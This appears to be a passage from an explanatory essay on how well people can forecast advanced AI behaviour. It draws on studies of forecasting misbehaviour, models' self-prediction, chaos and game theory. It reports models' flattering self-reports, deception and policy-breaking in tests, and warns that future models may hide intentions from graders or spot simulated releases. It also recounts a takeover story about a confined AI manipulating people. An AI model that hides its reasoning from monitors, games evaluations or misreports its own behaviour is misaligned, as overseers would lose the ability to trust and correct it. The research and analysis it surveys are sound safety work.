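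Simulation has two limits that better engineering won't remove. First, it is likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a one in ten chance of including it. Second, old conversations reflect what the old model could do. If a new model gains a very different ability, users will ask it for things that the sample doesn't contain, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work then.

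### Do weaker models predict a stronger one?

A simulation requires the new model to exist already. Chen and colleagues tried to forecast misbehaviour before the training that causes it. They wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given set of examples would make a given failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The questions covered 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each failure, where one option was the bad behaviour.

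The final test used the five most capable models and nine sets of examples, all held back until then, so every question involved both an unfamiliar model and unfamiliar data. The failure appeared in about 22% of the 426 test cases. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

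Leading language models did poorly when they read only a sample of the training data, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. When Chen and colleagues gave three of them a table of results from weaker models that had gone through the same training, the three models' scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven did not help further.

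The best forecaster was a simple statistical formula, which scored 0.80 without using any results for the data in question. It combined an AI auditor's judgement of how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, how often the target model already misbehaved, and how often each failure had appeared when weaker models were trained on other data. The last input mattered most, and the score fell to 0.66 when Chen and colleagues removed it. Evidence from weaker models therefore helped in both methods.

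The best forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, counting one term per question. A forecaster who gave every case a 22% chance would score about 0.17. The improvement is modest partly because models react differently to the same data. In the training cases, about 40% of the variation in results depended on the particular combination of model and data, which is hard to predict from other models' results, although some of that variation was noise.

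The increase in capability was also small. On a public capability index, the 12 weaker models scored between 9 and 23, and the five stronger ones between about 24 and 37. All five were weaker than the leading models that made the forecasts. The study is therefore evidence that a somewhat stronger model can be predicted from its predecessors, but it provides little evidence about a jump to a system of a different kind.

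*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) found a similar carry-over in models' internal activity. The study used the internal activity of an older model, Qwen2.5, as it read a prompt to predict the average internal activity of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, as they wrote their answers. These predictions were only slightly less accurate than those based on the newer model's own activity. However, all three models are small, and predicting the average activity over a whole answer falls far short of predicting the answer itself.

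### Learning one model's habits

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a forecaster can try to use it to predict what the model would do on another occasion. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained two forecasters to do this from a single example of the model's reasoning. One predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer if it ran again. The other predicted how much the answer depended on each part of the question. Both started as copies of the model they predicted.

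For Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, the first forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the model's real behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far more capable, scored only 0.22 and 0.27 when given the same reasoning. On the other task, the trained forecaster scored 0.65 and the two large models 0.42 and 0.52. As with Maia in chess, familiarity with the target mattered more for prediction than general ability.

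This familiarity didn't carry over well to new material. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on two kinds of reasoning problem and tested them on a third. Before further training, the correlations for repeated answers were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12, depending on which kind they had left out. After brief training on the new problems, they rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. Forecasts of which parts of the question mattered transferred better, at 0.37 to 0.65 before the extra training. A distribution shift can therefore cause the forecaster to fail as well as the agent, because the forecaster's knowledge also comes from the old conditions.

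### Asking the model about itself

The simplest way to predict a model's behaviour would be to ask the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would show a behaviour in different situations, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The nine sets of tests covered behaviours including bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer.

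| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

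The models' answers about themselves seem to contain some information about how AI systems behave, but very little about the particular model. A model's answers matched its own behaviour hardly better than they matched the behaviour of other models. The answers were also too flattering. In tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models working from a description estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence about what it will do.

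More capable models did not clearly give more accurate reports of their own behaviour. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for their direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for those of smaller models, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest advantage. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models' self-reports partly described how they had behaved before the training.

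The best predictor in the table was the measured behaviour of other models. It worked because models often find the same situations difficult or tempting, and it fails where they differ. In one set of tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, its correlation was −0.09, and nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. Evidence from other systems was thus least useful on the kind of task that matters for predicting a new system that acts for itself. Some models may also have recognised these public tests, and the researchers had no way to detect this.

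### The gap in ability that nobody has tested

These studies differ in their methods, but none of them asks a much weaker forecaster to predict a much stronger system.

| Study | Forecaster | System to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The new model itself, with a grader from the same series | New GPT-5 models |
| Chen and colleagues | Leading models, or a formula that used one as an auditor | Older and weaker models |
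| Levy and colleagues | Trained copies of the target, compared with much larger models | Small reasoning models |
| Blandfort and Pawar | The model itself and other current models | 12 small to leading models |
| He and Jiralerspong | A predictor using a small older model | Small newer models |

Each of these methods would probably be less reliable for a superintelligence, which would be more capable than the people and models trying to predict it. A simulated release works only if the system mistakes it for real use, and a more capable system might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed. Graders often need to read a model's reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Results from weaker models might also carry over less well as the gap in capability widens. Nobody has measured how much worse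 these problems would make the forecasts.

The move-matching figures from chess are the closest evidence, but chess has fixed rules and a known goal, so they don't directly show how well past behaviour predicts behaviour when conditions change and the goal is uncertain.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap by asking models from 2023 to predict how models from 2026 behave in unfamiliar conditions, then repeating the test with models from each year in between as the forecasters. The results would show how quickly accuracy falls as the forecasting model gets weaker, but only across differences in ability that already exist. Applying them to a superintelligence would still require extrapolation.

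## How far ahead can anyone predict in a changing environment?

The medical AI faced only one change, the second drug, whereas the weather, the fuel market and the harbours keep changing after the shipping planner has given its orders. Some systems of this kind are chaotic, which means that small errors in a forecast grow so quickly that extra intelligence hardly helps anyone predict further ahead.

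### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast errors grow in a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball rolls without friction, and nobody touches it after the launch. The aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *e* when it reaches a disk of radius *R*.

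1. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *e*/*R*.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two.
3. The ball then travels at least the distance *L* to the next disk, so it arrives there off course by at least 2*Le*/*R*.

With *L* at 5 cm and *R* at 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces make it at least 5¹² (about 244 million) times larger, which is 2.4 cm or more. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

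The **prediction horizon** is the time after which errors in a forecast have grown as large as the thing forecast. To find it for the pinball, set the initial error times 5ⁿ equal to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, then solve for *n*:

n = ln(tolerance / initial error) / ln 5

The table uses a tolerance of 2 cm.

| Initial error | Horizon in bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
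| A million times smaller (one atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the forecaster already knows the rules, which are simple geometry.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics forbids an initial error smaller than an atom. This seems too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle alone would allow an error about ten million times smaller, although real disks are made of atoms and can't be that smooth. But even that much extra precision would let us predict only ten more bounces.

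The weather is the best-known natural example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than the historical averages for the place. Forecasts within that limit have improved slowly but steadily. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about four days from four decades of better instruments and far faster computers.

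It is harder to say which parts of human life are chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that markets are probably chaotic to some extent. It also reports that where chaos occurs in networks of neurons, errors typically grow severalfold in less than a second. If such errors spread through the whole brain, even a perfect copy of a person would soon stop matching the original. But people predict one another fairly well in everyday life, so much of what they do can't depend on chaos of this kind.

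### What the agent misses and what the observer misses

A prediction horizon limits the agent's own plans. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No agent, however intelligent, could plan this, because the chain would pass through too many systems that amplify tiny errors.

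The horizon also limits an observer's forecasts of results, even if she knows exactly what the agent wants. Suppose she knows that the shipping planner wants the lowest possible fuel bill. She may still be unable to predict which of two harbour towns will be richer in ten years, if that depends on where a storm sinks a ship. The planner can't foresee the storm either, and it isn't trying to make either town rich.

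In a chaotic system, the agent's predictive advantage over the observer is smaller than the difference in their abilities suggests. An agent with instruments a thousand times better than hers can predict the pinball's path only four bounces further than she can. But the agent may also be able to influence where the ball goes.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger notes that good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. They don't calculate twelve bounces ahead, and they score most of their points in the parts of the machine where the ball's motion is predictable.

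Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilled any player can be. Critics reply that his calculation concerns a ball that nobody touches, so it shows how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path but not how well she can play. If she can set the path to within 0.1 mm, the error grows to 1.25 cm after three bounces. If she could correct the path to the same accuracy after every third bounce, the error would never exceed 1.25 cm, and she could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without predicting more than three bounces ahead.

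Frequent correction replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each of which needs to last only until the next correction. A thermostat doesn't even need a weather forecast. Engineers hold turbulent hot gas in place inside experimental fusion reactors by measuring it and adjusting the magnets many times a second.

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018), a working paper that an economics journal published in 2021, uses a mathematical model to study how much long forecasts add for someone who can keep correcting. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a number, such as how many ships to keep in one ocean. The ideal number changes over time, and she loses more the further she is from it. Changing the number also has a cost, which rises with the square of the change. Moving four ships at once costs 16 units, while moving one ship in each of four periods costs 4, so she has a reason to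 want early warnings.

Millner and Heyen modeled a decision-maker who receives new forecasts of every future period as time passes. They gave her a fixed total amount of forecasting accuracy and calculated how she should divide it between the near and distant future. Most of it should go to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Forecasts more than ten periods ahead were worth very little, even when changing her decisions was very expensive. An accurate short-range forecast can correct a bad long-range one before the period arrives, so she loses little by lacking a good long-range forecast.

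The result depends on the decision-maker being able to change her mind. AEA contrasts this with farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch later. An agent whose plan needs one irreversible step, such as starting a war, is more like these farmers. Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the environment she is forecasting. They consider this reasonable for a town adapting to climate change but not for the whole world trying to limit it, and it would be a poor assumption for a superintelligence.

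The planner's owners can still expect a low fuel bill because the planner keeps steering towards one. But steering makes a result predictable only if the planner keeps correcting it, and the planner doesn't correct the wealth of the two harbour towns.

Steering a chaotic process also requires the agent to keep intervening. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day as new errors build up. If an agent sets off a chaotic process and then leaves it alone, its plan will fail beyond the prediction horizon. The observer can therefore bound what the agent can do from a distance, but this offers little reassurance if the agent can act every day.

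### Predicting averages

Forecasters often don't need to predict every detail. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions (*Prediction*, 2010), but anyone can still predict the room's temperature. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler, larger-scale one is called coarse-graining.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied Wolfram's rows of black and white cells, some of which nobody can predict in detail without running every step. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and tested how often the shorter row followed a fixed rule of its own.

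One of these systems, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The row of blocks follows a simple rule, under which black regions shrink steadily from the edges. The small details are still hard to predict, but anyone can forecast how long a large black region will last.

They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 systems they tried. They don't know whether the other 16 lack one or whether their computers were too slow to find it. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every system of this kind has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

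This is encouraging, but the search looked for *any* predictable large-scale feature, and the one it finds may not matter to anyone. For example, one coarse description of Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, records only that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the first step. That bound is correct but gives almost no information about what the system will do.

Averages can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose long-run statistics drift unpredictably, and others that settle into one of several very different patterns depending on how they start. A forecaster might know the usual number of storms in a year without knowing whether the climate is about to switch to a different pattern. Players who keep learning from one another can also produce chaos.

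### Does extra ability pay off over long periods?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the idea of a prediction horizon to competition between people and AI. They accept that future systems may far exceed people in many fields, but argue that this advantage will be largest in work that someone can judge soon after it is finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and much smaller in setting a strategy for a company or country over many years.

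A sophisticated simulation easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks the further ahead it forecasts. Eventually both do no better than the historical average, and the simulation's extra computing power is wasted. If strategy in business and politics works the same way, a company run by a superhuman AI might do little better than one with a human chief executive who uses AI engineers and advisers.

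Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
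| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

They argue that quick thinking is not the key to leadership, because the heads of large companies score below doctors yet earn three times as much. If it were the key, the best-paid leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average.

The table is weak evidence. Chief executives of larger companies score higher, which suggests that ability does matter for bigger jobs. AI Impacts adds that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma, when they choose a leader. An AI might not face this trade-off. And all these people are within about one standard deviation of each other, so we can't infer from their scores what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

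AI Impacts also disputes the inference from weather to strategy. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is difficult, so a more intelligent agent may find better ones. Chaos lowers the benefit of additional intelligence, but the argument doesn't show that the benefit is close to zero. People also do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. A reader of the essay raised a simpler objection, that Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long-range strategy works, since an AI needs only one.

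Steering is a more serious problem for their argument. If an agent can reach a distant goal through many short corrections, it can come out ahead after ten years by being better each week. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much better than people at this kind of short-range work, and in Millner and Heyen's model, short-range forecasts provide most of the value.

Their best answer is that people will have short-range AI too. A human chief executive with superb forecasts for the coming week can also adjust her plans every week. The dispute is then about whether people who keep the final decision can act as quickly and as well as an agent that doesn't have to wait for them. The pinball calculation can't settle this, because it includes no opponents.

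Barak and Edelman also expect long-range planning to be hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only when it finishes a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, if they can tell what counts as progress.

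### When the agent changes the rules

Economists have a harder job than meteorologists, because the people they study change their behaviour when the government changes its policy, while the basic laws of the weather stay the same. Robert Lucas made this point about policy in 1976, and it is known as the Lucas critique.

As the encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique* sets out, Lucas described an economy by its present state *y*, outside influences *x* such as government policy, random shocks *ε*, and a set of fixed numbers *θ* that economists estimate from past records:

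next state = F(y, x, θ, ε)

To forecast the effect of a new policy, an economist changes *x* and keeps *F* and *θ* the same. But *F* and *θ* summarise how people chose to act under the old policy. If the new policy gives them a reason to act differently, the old *F* and *θ* are wrong.

An invented example shows how this happens. In some country, unemployment is 6% whenever inflation is what people expected. Each extra point of inflation that they didn't expect lowers unemployment by half a point, because wages agreed in advance have become cheap for employers. For many years, inflation has varied around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who looks only at the records finds that

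unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The equation fits every year, and it implies that raising inflation to 6% for good would cut unemployment to 4%. The government tries it. Workers soon expect 6% inflation and ask for wages to match, so unemployment returns to 6%. The equation has become

unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation

The economist couldn't have foreseen the problem from more records of the years of low inflation, just as data from more patients at the same clinics couldn't have shown how the medical AI would respond to the second drug. Similarly, models that economists built in the late 1960s failed in the 1970s to predict the effects of unusually large deficits and rapid growth in the money supply.

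After a small change in policy, the numbers in the old equation may shift so little that it is still accurate enough to use. A superintelligence acting on a large scale would be more like a government that adopts an entirely new policy, and then another before anyone has adjusted to the first.

Lucas's followers tried to solve the problem by modelling people's goals and the limits on what they can do, which change less than their habits. This works less well when technology is changing too, because technology sets many of those limits. In the early 1950s, dockers unloaded most cargo by hand, and London was one of the busiest ports in the world. Then shipping companies adopted standard containers, which needed deep water and open land more than a large workforce. London's old docks had closed by the early 1980s, and Felixstowe, a minor harbour before containers, became Britain's largest container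 port. Nobody could have predicted this from London's traffic records.

An agent that invented many such technologies would remove many of the regularities that forecasters rely on. Forecasters couldn't adjust for the inventions by working out in advance what they would be, as Popper argued. The laws of physics and any bounds based on them would still hold, but a forecast based on how ports or elections usually work might not.

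### The same horizon in less time

The pinball forecast fails after a certain number of bounces, so how many seconds it lasts depends on the ball's speed. At one metre per second, a ball crossing 5 cm gaps makes 12 bounces in 0.6 seconds. At two metres per second, the same 12 bounces take 0.3 seconds, so the forecast fails in half the time.

The same may apply to technology. Suppose a forecaster can predict roughly where an industry will be after five rounds of invention. If each round takes four years, her forecast is good for 20 years. If AI researchers cut each round to four months, it is good for 20 months. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that errors grow with each invention rather than with each year.

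Some processes won't speed up. Crops will still need a season to grow, and weather forecasts will still fail after about ten days. New factories also take time to build, which may slow the spread of an invention that took an afternoon to find. The prediction horizon, measured in years, would therefore shrink most in software and finance, where an agent can act without waiting for physical processes.

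The faster an agent acts, the more easily it can keep its own results on course, and the less its human supervisors can foresee about everything it isn't trying to control. For example, a planner that can revise its routes every minute only needs to forecast a minute ahead, while supervisors who meet once a month need to forecast a month ahead.

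## Can capable agents predict each other?

Two rival shipping planners have to predict the weather and each other. Making both planners more intelligent doesn't obviously help them predict each other, since each gets better at forecasting but also becomes harder to predict.

### A box that defeats every prediction

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes an easily built box with a red light and a green light. Before the box lights up, someone has to type in which colour it will show, and the wiring then turns on the other one.

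Nobody who has to type her prediction into the box can get it right, however well she knows the wiring. She can work out that the box will show green if she types "red" and red if she types "green", so either prediction will be wrong. More computing power doesn't help, because her prediction is one of the causes of the result. But a bystander who sees what she types, and keeps his own prediction to himself, will be right every time.

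In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version that works without anyone revealing a prediction. The device repeats the predictor's calculation and then does the opposite, provided it can finish the calculation in time. A superintelligence might be able to do this to a human forecaster even if she kept her forecast secret.

Ismael points out that predictions have almost no effect on the tides but can change elections and share prices. An agent resembles the box only when it gains by proving the forecaster wrong. A chess engine that knew the club player's guess would still play the guessed move if it was the best one. No agent can prove a bound such as "the light will be red or green" wrong.

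### Matching pennies for private prizes

Players in a contest rarely announce their predictions, but their moves can reveal them. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) show the consequences in the game of matching pennies. Alice and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the pennies match. Otherwise, Bob wins.

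If the prize is always a dollar, the game has one **Nash equilibrium**, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player shows heads at random with probability one half. Neither can tell which side the other's penny will show, but each correctly predicts the probabilities, and Foster and Young require only that of a good predictor.

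Now suppose the loser buys the winner a snack, which depends on the sides the two pennies show. If both show heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Alice shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack or minds paying for it.

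After ten rounds, Bob seems to be alternating between heads and tails, with tails next. If Alice predicts tails, she will show tails to match him. But if Bob is also a good predictor, he will foresee this and show heads, making her prediction wrong. The same problem arises with any firm prediction, because it leads to a firm action that the other player can foresee and exploit. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

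A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to him. Here is what the four results might be worth to Bob, with invented numbers:

| | Alice shows heads | Alice shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bob shows heads | buys a cone, −2 | eats chips, +2 |
| Bob shows tails | drinks a coke, +1 | buys a milkshake, −3 |

If Bob thinks Alice will show heads with probability *p*, then heads is worth 2 − 4*p* to him and tails is worth 4*p* − 3. These are equal only when *p* is 0.625. In Foster and Young's example, Bob forecasts a probability of 0.127 from the record. Heads is then worth about 1.5 and tails about −2.5, so he shows heads for certain.

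Bob's forecast depends only on his starting beliefs and the record of play, because he can't learn anything about Alice's tastes from his own. Ten rounds with four possible results each give 4¹⁰ possible records, so he could hold at most 1,048,576 different forecasts. But his point of indifference could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The chance that it exactly equals one of those forecasts is zero, however long the record is, so someone makes a bad prediction in every round.

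This version of the argument, which goes back to the economist James Jordan in 1993, assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. In outline, their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose both players predict each other well for many rounds in a row.
2. Each can secure an average of about zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. Since their forecasts are accurate, both must expect to earn about zero.
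3. If either were almost certain to show one side in some round, the other would foresee it and expect to earn more. Both must therefore keep choosing at random throughout.
4. That requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

The full theorem covers any finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomize over all their moves in every equilibrium. Each payoff is adjusted by a small random amount, fixed before the first round and known only to the player who receives that payoff. If the adjustments are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts falls to zero, so occasional bad forecasts don't count as failure.

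The theorem holds for any starting beliefs and any way of learning from the record. Unlike the copying argument, it doesn't depend on a gap in ability, since both players reason perfectly.

The theorem has limits, however. If Alice and Bob knew each other's tastes, they could calculate the equilibrium and play it. They also learn only by watching each other's moves, so the theorem doesn't apply if one can inspect how the other makes decisions. Nor does the argument work for the many games that have an equilibrium without any mixing. Foster and Young add that if the adjustments follow a bell curve, prediction can fail in any game, but only because a large enough adjustment may turn the game into something like matching pennies, which is very unlikely for many games. Finally, the proof assumes that the players maximise exactly, so it doesn't cover an agent that tosses a coin whenever two options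 are nearly equal.

### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a seemingly opposite result, that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that each player chooses the best strategy given his beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

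A small grain is enough because each observation multiplies the odds. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Bob repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and otherwise thinks he tosses a fair coin. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds that he is following it. After ten such rounds the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after twenty the pattern is about a thousand times more likely than the fair coin.

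The economist John Nachbar objected that rational players may be unable to hold such beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other tosses a coin with some unknown, fixed bias. The best reply to this belief is nearly always to show one side with certainty, and that side changes as the record of past play grows. Neither player behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, so each has ruled out what the other is actually doing.

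*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which each agent's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes the other will cooperate until some chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, to the list of possible strategies, the best reply is no longer on the list. An agent that learns this way usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, so two equally powerful agents usually can't learn about each other this way.

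Leike and colleagues found a way round this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Like Ismael's box, a program could use the oracle to look up its own likelier output and then produce the other. The oracle answers questions about that program at random, giving each answer half the time. The program's output is then random too, so neither answer is wrong.

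They used the oracle to define a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the class. Agents in this class can therefore assign some probability to facing opponents exactly as capable as themselves.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supply one. They show that in matching pennies with known payoffs, such agents eventually come close to an equilibrium. If the agents care mainly about the next few rounds, they end up playing heads about half the time.

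This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their payoffs can be any number in a range, which makes exact indifference infinitely unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a computer can specify, and the oracle's answers are flexible enough to make two options exactly equal.

If the agents don't know the rules of the game, a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one agent repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. The second could win more by changing, but it never experiments because it started out almost certain that any change would bring it nothing forever. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each one now seems, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This makes agents experiment enough to reach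 an approximate equilibrium.

These results prove that mutual prediction is logically possible, which Nachbar's argument had put in doubt. They are of little use for forecasting real agents, because no computer can run the oracle exactly. A program can eventually approximate the oracle's answers to any desired accuracy, but nobody can tell when it has reached that accuracy. The results also require all the agents to consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption to make about rivals.

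### Which games does the 2026 proof leave out?

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (March 2026) proves without using oracles that certain agents built on language models eventually play a repeated game almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. These agents choose somewhat randomly, so they don't maximise exactly. Each agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by how likely each seems, and plays the best reply to it.

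Learning can settle down even when each agent is trying to predict another that is also learning. According to Kang, this is possible because each agent tries to learn the rule its opponent uses to choose its next move from the record of play, rather than a fixed move. That rule can stay the same even when it includes learning.

The proof requires that each agent choose among a finite menu of hypotheses, that the menu include the opponent's true strategy, and that play eventually reveal which hypothesis is right, or at least leave only hypotheses that call for the same reply. It also excludes some games. To identify them, we can calculate two numbers for each player:

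- the least the opponents can hold her to if she replies as well as possible to what they do
- the most she can get by fixing one move in advance, if the opponents then make their best reply, and the worst one for her where several are equally good

The proof excludes any game in which the second number is lower than the first for every player. Matching pennies is one such game. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the first number is ½, because the opponent can hold the player to that by tossing a fair coin. The second is 0, because a penny fixed in advance can always be beaten. The same is true for the other player. Kang names rock-paper-scissors as another example.

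It excludes every game of pure conflict to which Foster and Young's theorem applies. If a player could do as well with a fixed move as by mixing, the game would have an equilibrium in which she doesn't mix, and their theorem assumes there isn't one. The two results are compatible because they cover different games. Perfectly rational agents with private payoffs fail to predict each other in contests where being predictable is a disadvantage, while agents with suitable beliefs succeed in other games.

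Kang also extended the proof to agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy private rewards, and tested the theory with the model Qwen 3.5-27B playing against itself in five repeated games. Agents that predicted only the next move could reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they generally couldn't sustain patterns that depend on later rewards. Agents that reasoned about whole strategies could. The results fit the theory, but the model picked its hypotheses from a prepared list of strategies, and with real opponents no such list would be sure to include the strategy they use.

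### When several results are stable

Even if two agents are sure to reach an equilibrium, a forecaster may not know which one. Suppose two shipping planners want to exchange cargo at either North Harbour or South Harbour, and have to send their ships without consulting each other. North has better cranes. The table shows what each company gains:

| | Second planner chooses North | Second planner chooses South |
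|---|---|---|
| First planner chooses North | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First planner chooses South | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose North or both choose South, neither gains by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, each picks North with 40% probability, so they meet only 52% of the time and each gain 1.2 on average.

North is the best choice only for a planner who thinks the other is at least 40% likely to go there. If the companies have always met at South, each planner has good reason to expect the other to go there again, and a cleverer planner would come to the same conclusion. A forecaster would learn more here from the companies' past meetings than from any measure of the planners' intelligence.

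In this game, a published prediction can make itself come true. Ismael notes that a machine asked what answer it is about to display can't be wrong, whatever it displays. Similarly, if both planners read the same shipping newspaper and it forecasts that they will choose North, each has a reason to choose North. In matching pennies, a published prediction would give one player a reason to do the opposite.

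Larger games make the problem worse. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) write in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that complicated games typically have many equilibria. With the best known methods, the time needed to find even one grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Repetition adds more. Suppose two companies set a high or a low freight rate every week. They earn 3 each if both rates are high and 1 each if both are low. If only one company charges the low rate, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single week, the low rate is better whatever the rival does. But if the companies expect to compete indefinitely, each can threaten to charge the low rate for ever if the other undercuts it. A company that undercuts then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later week, so patient companies keep their rates high.

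The same threat can support less equal arrangements. For example, the first company might undercut the second every fourth week. The first then averages 3.5 and the second 2.25. The second accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1.

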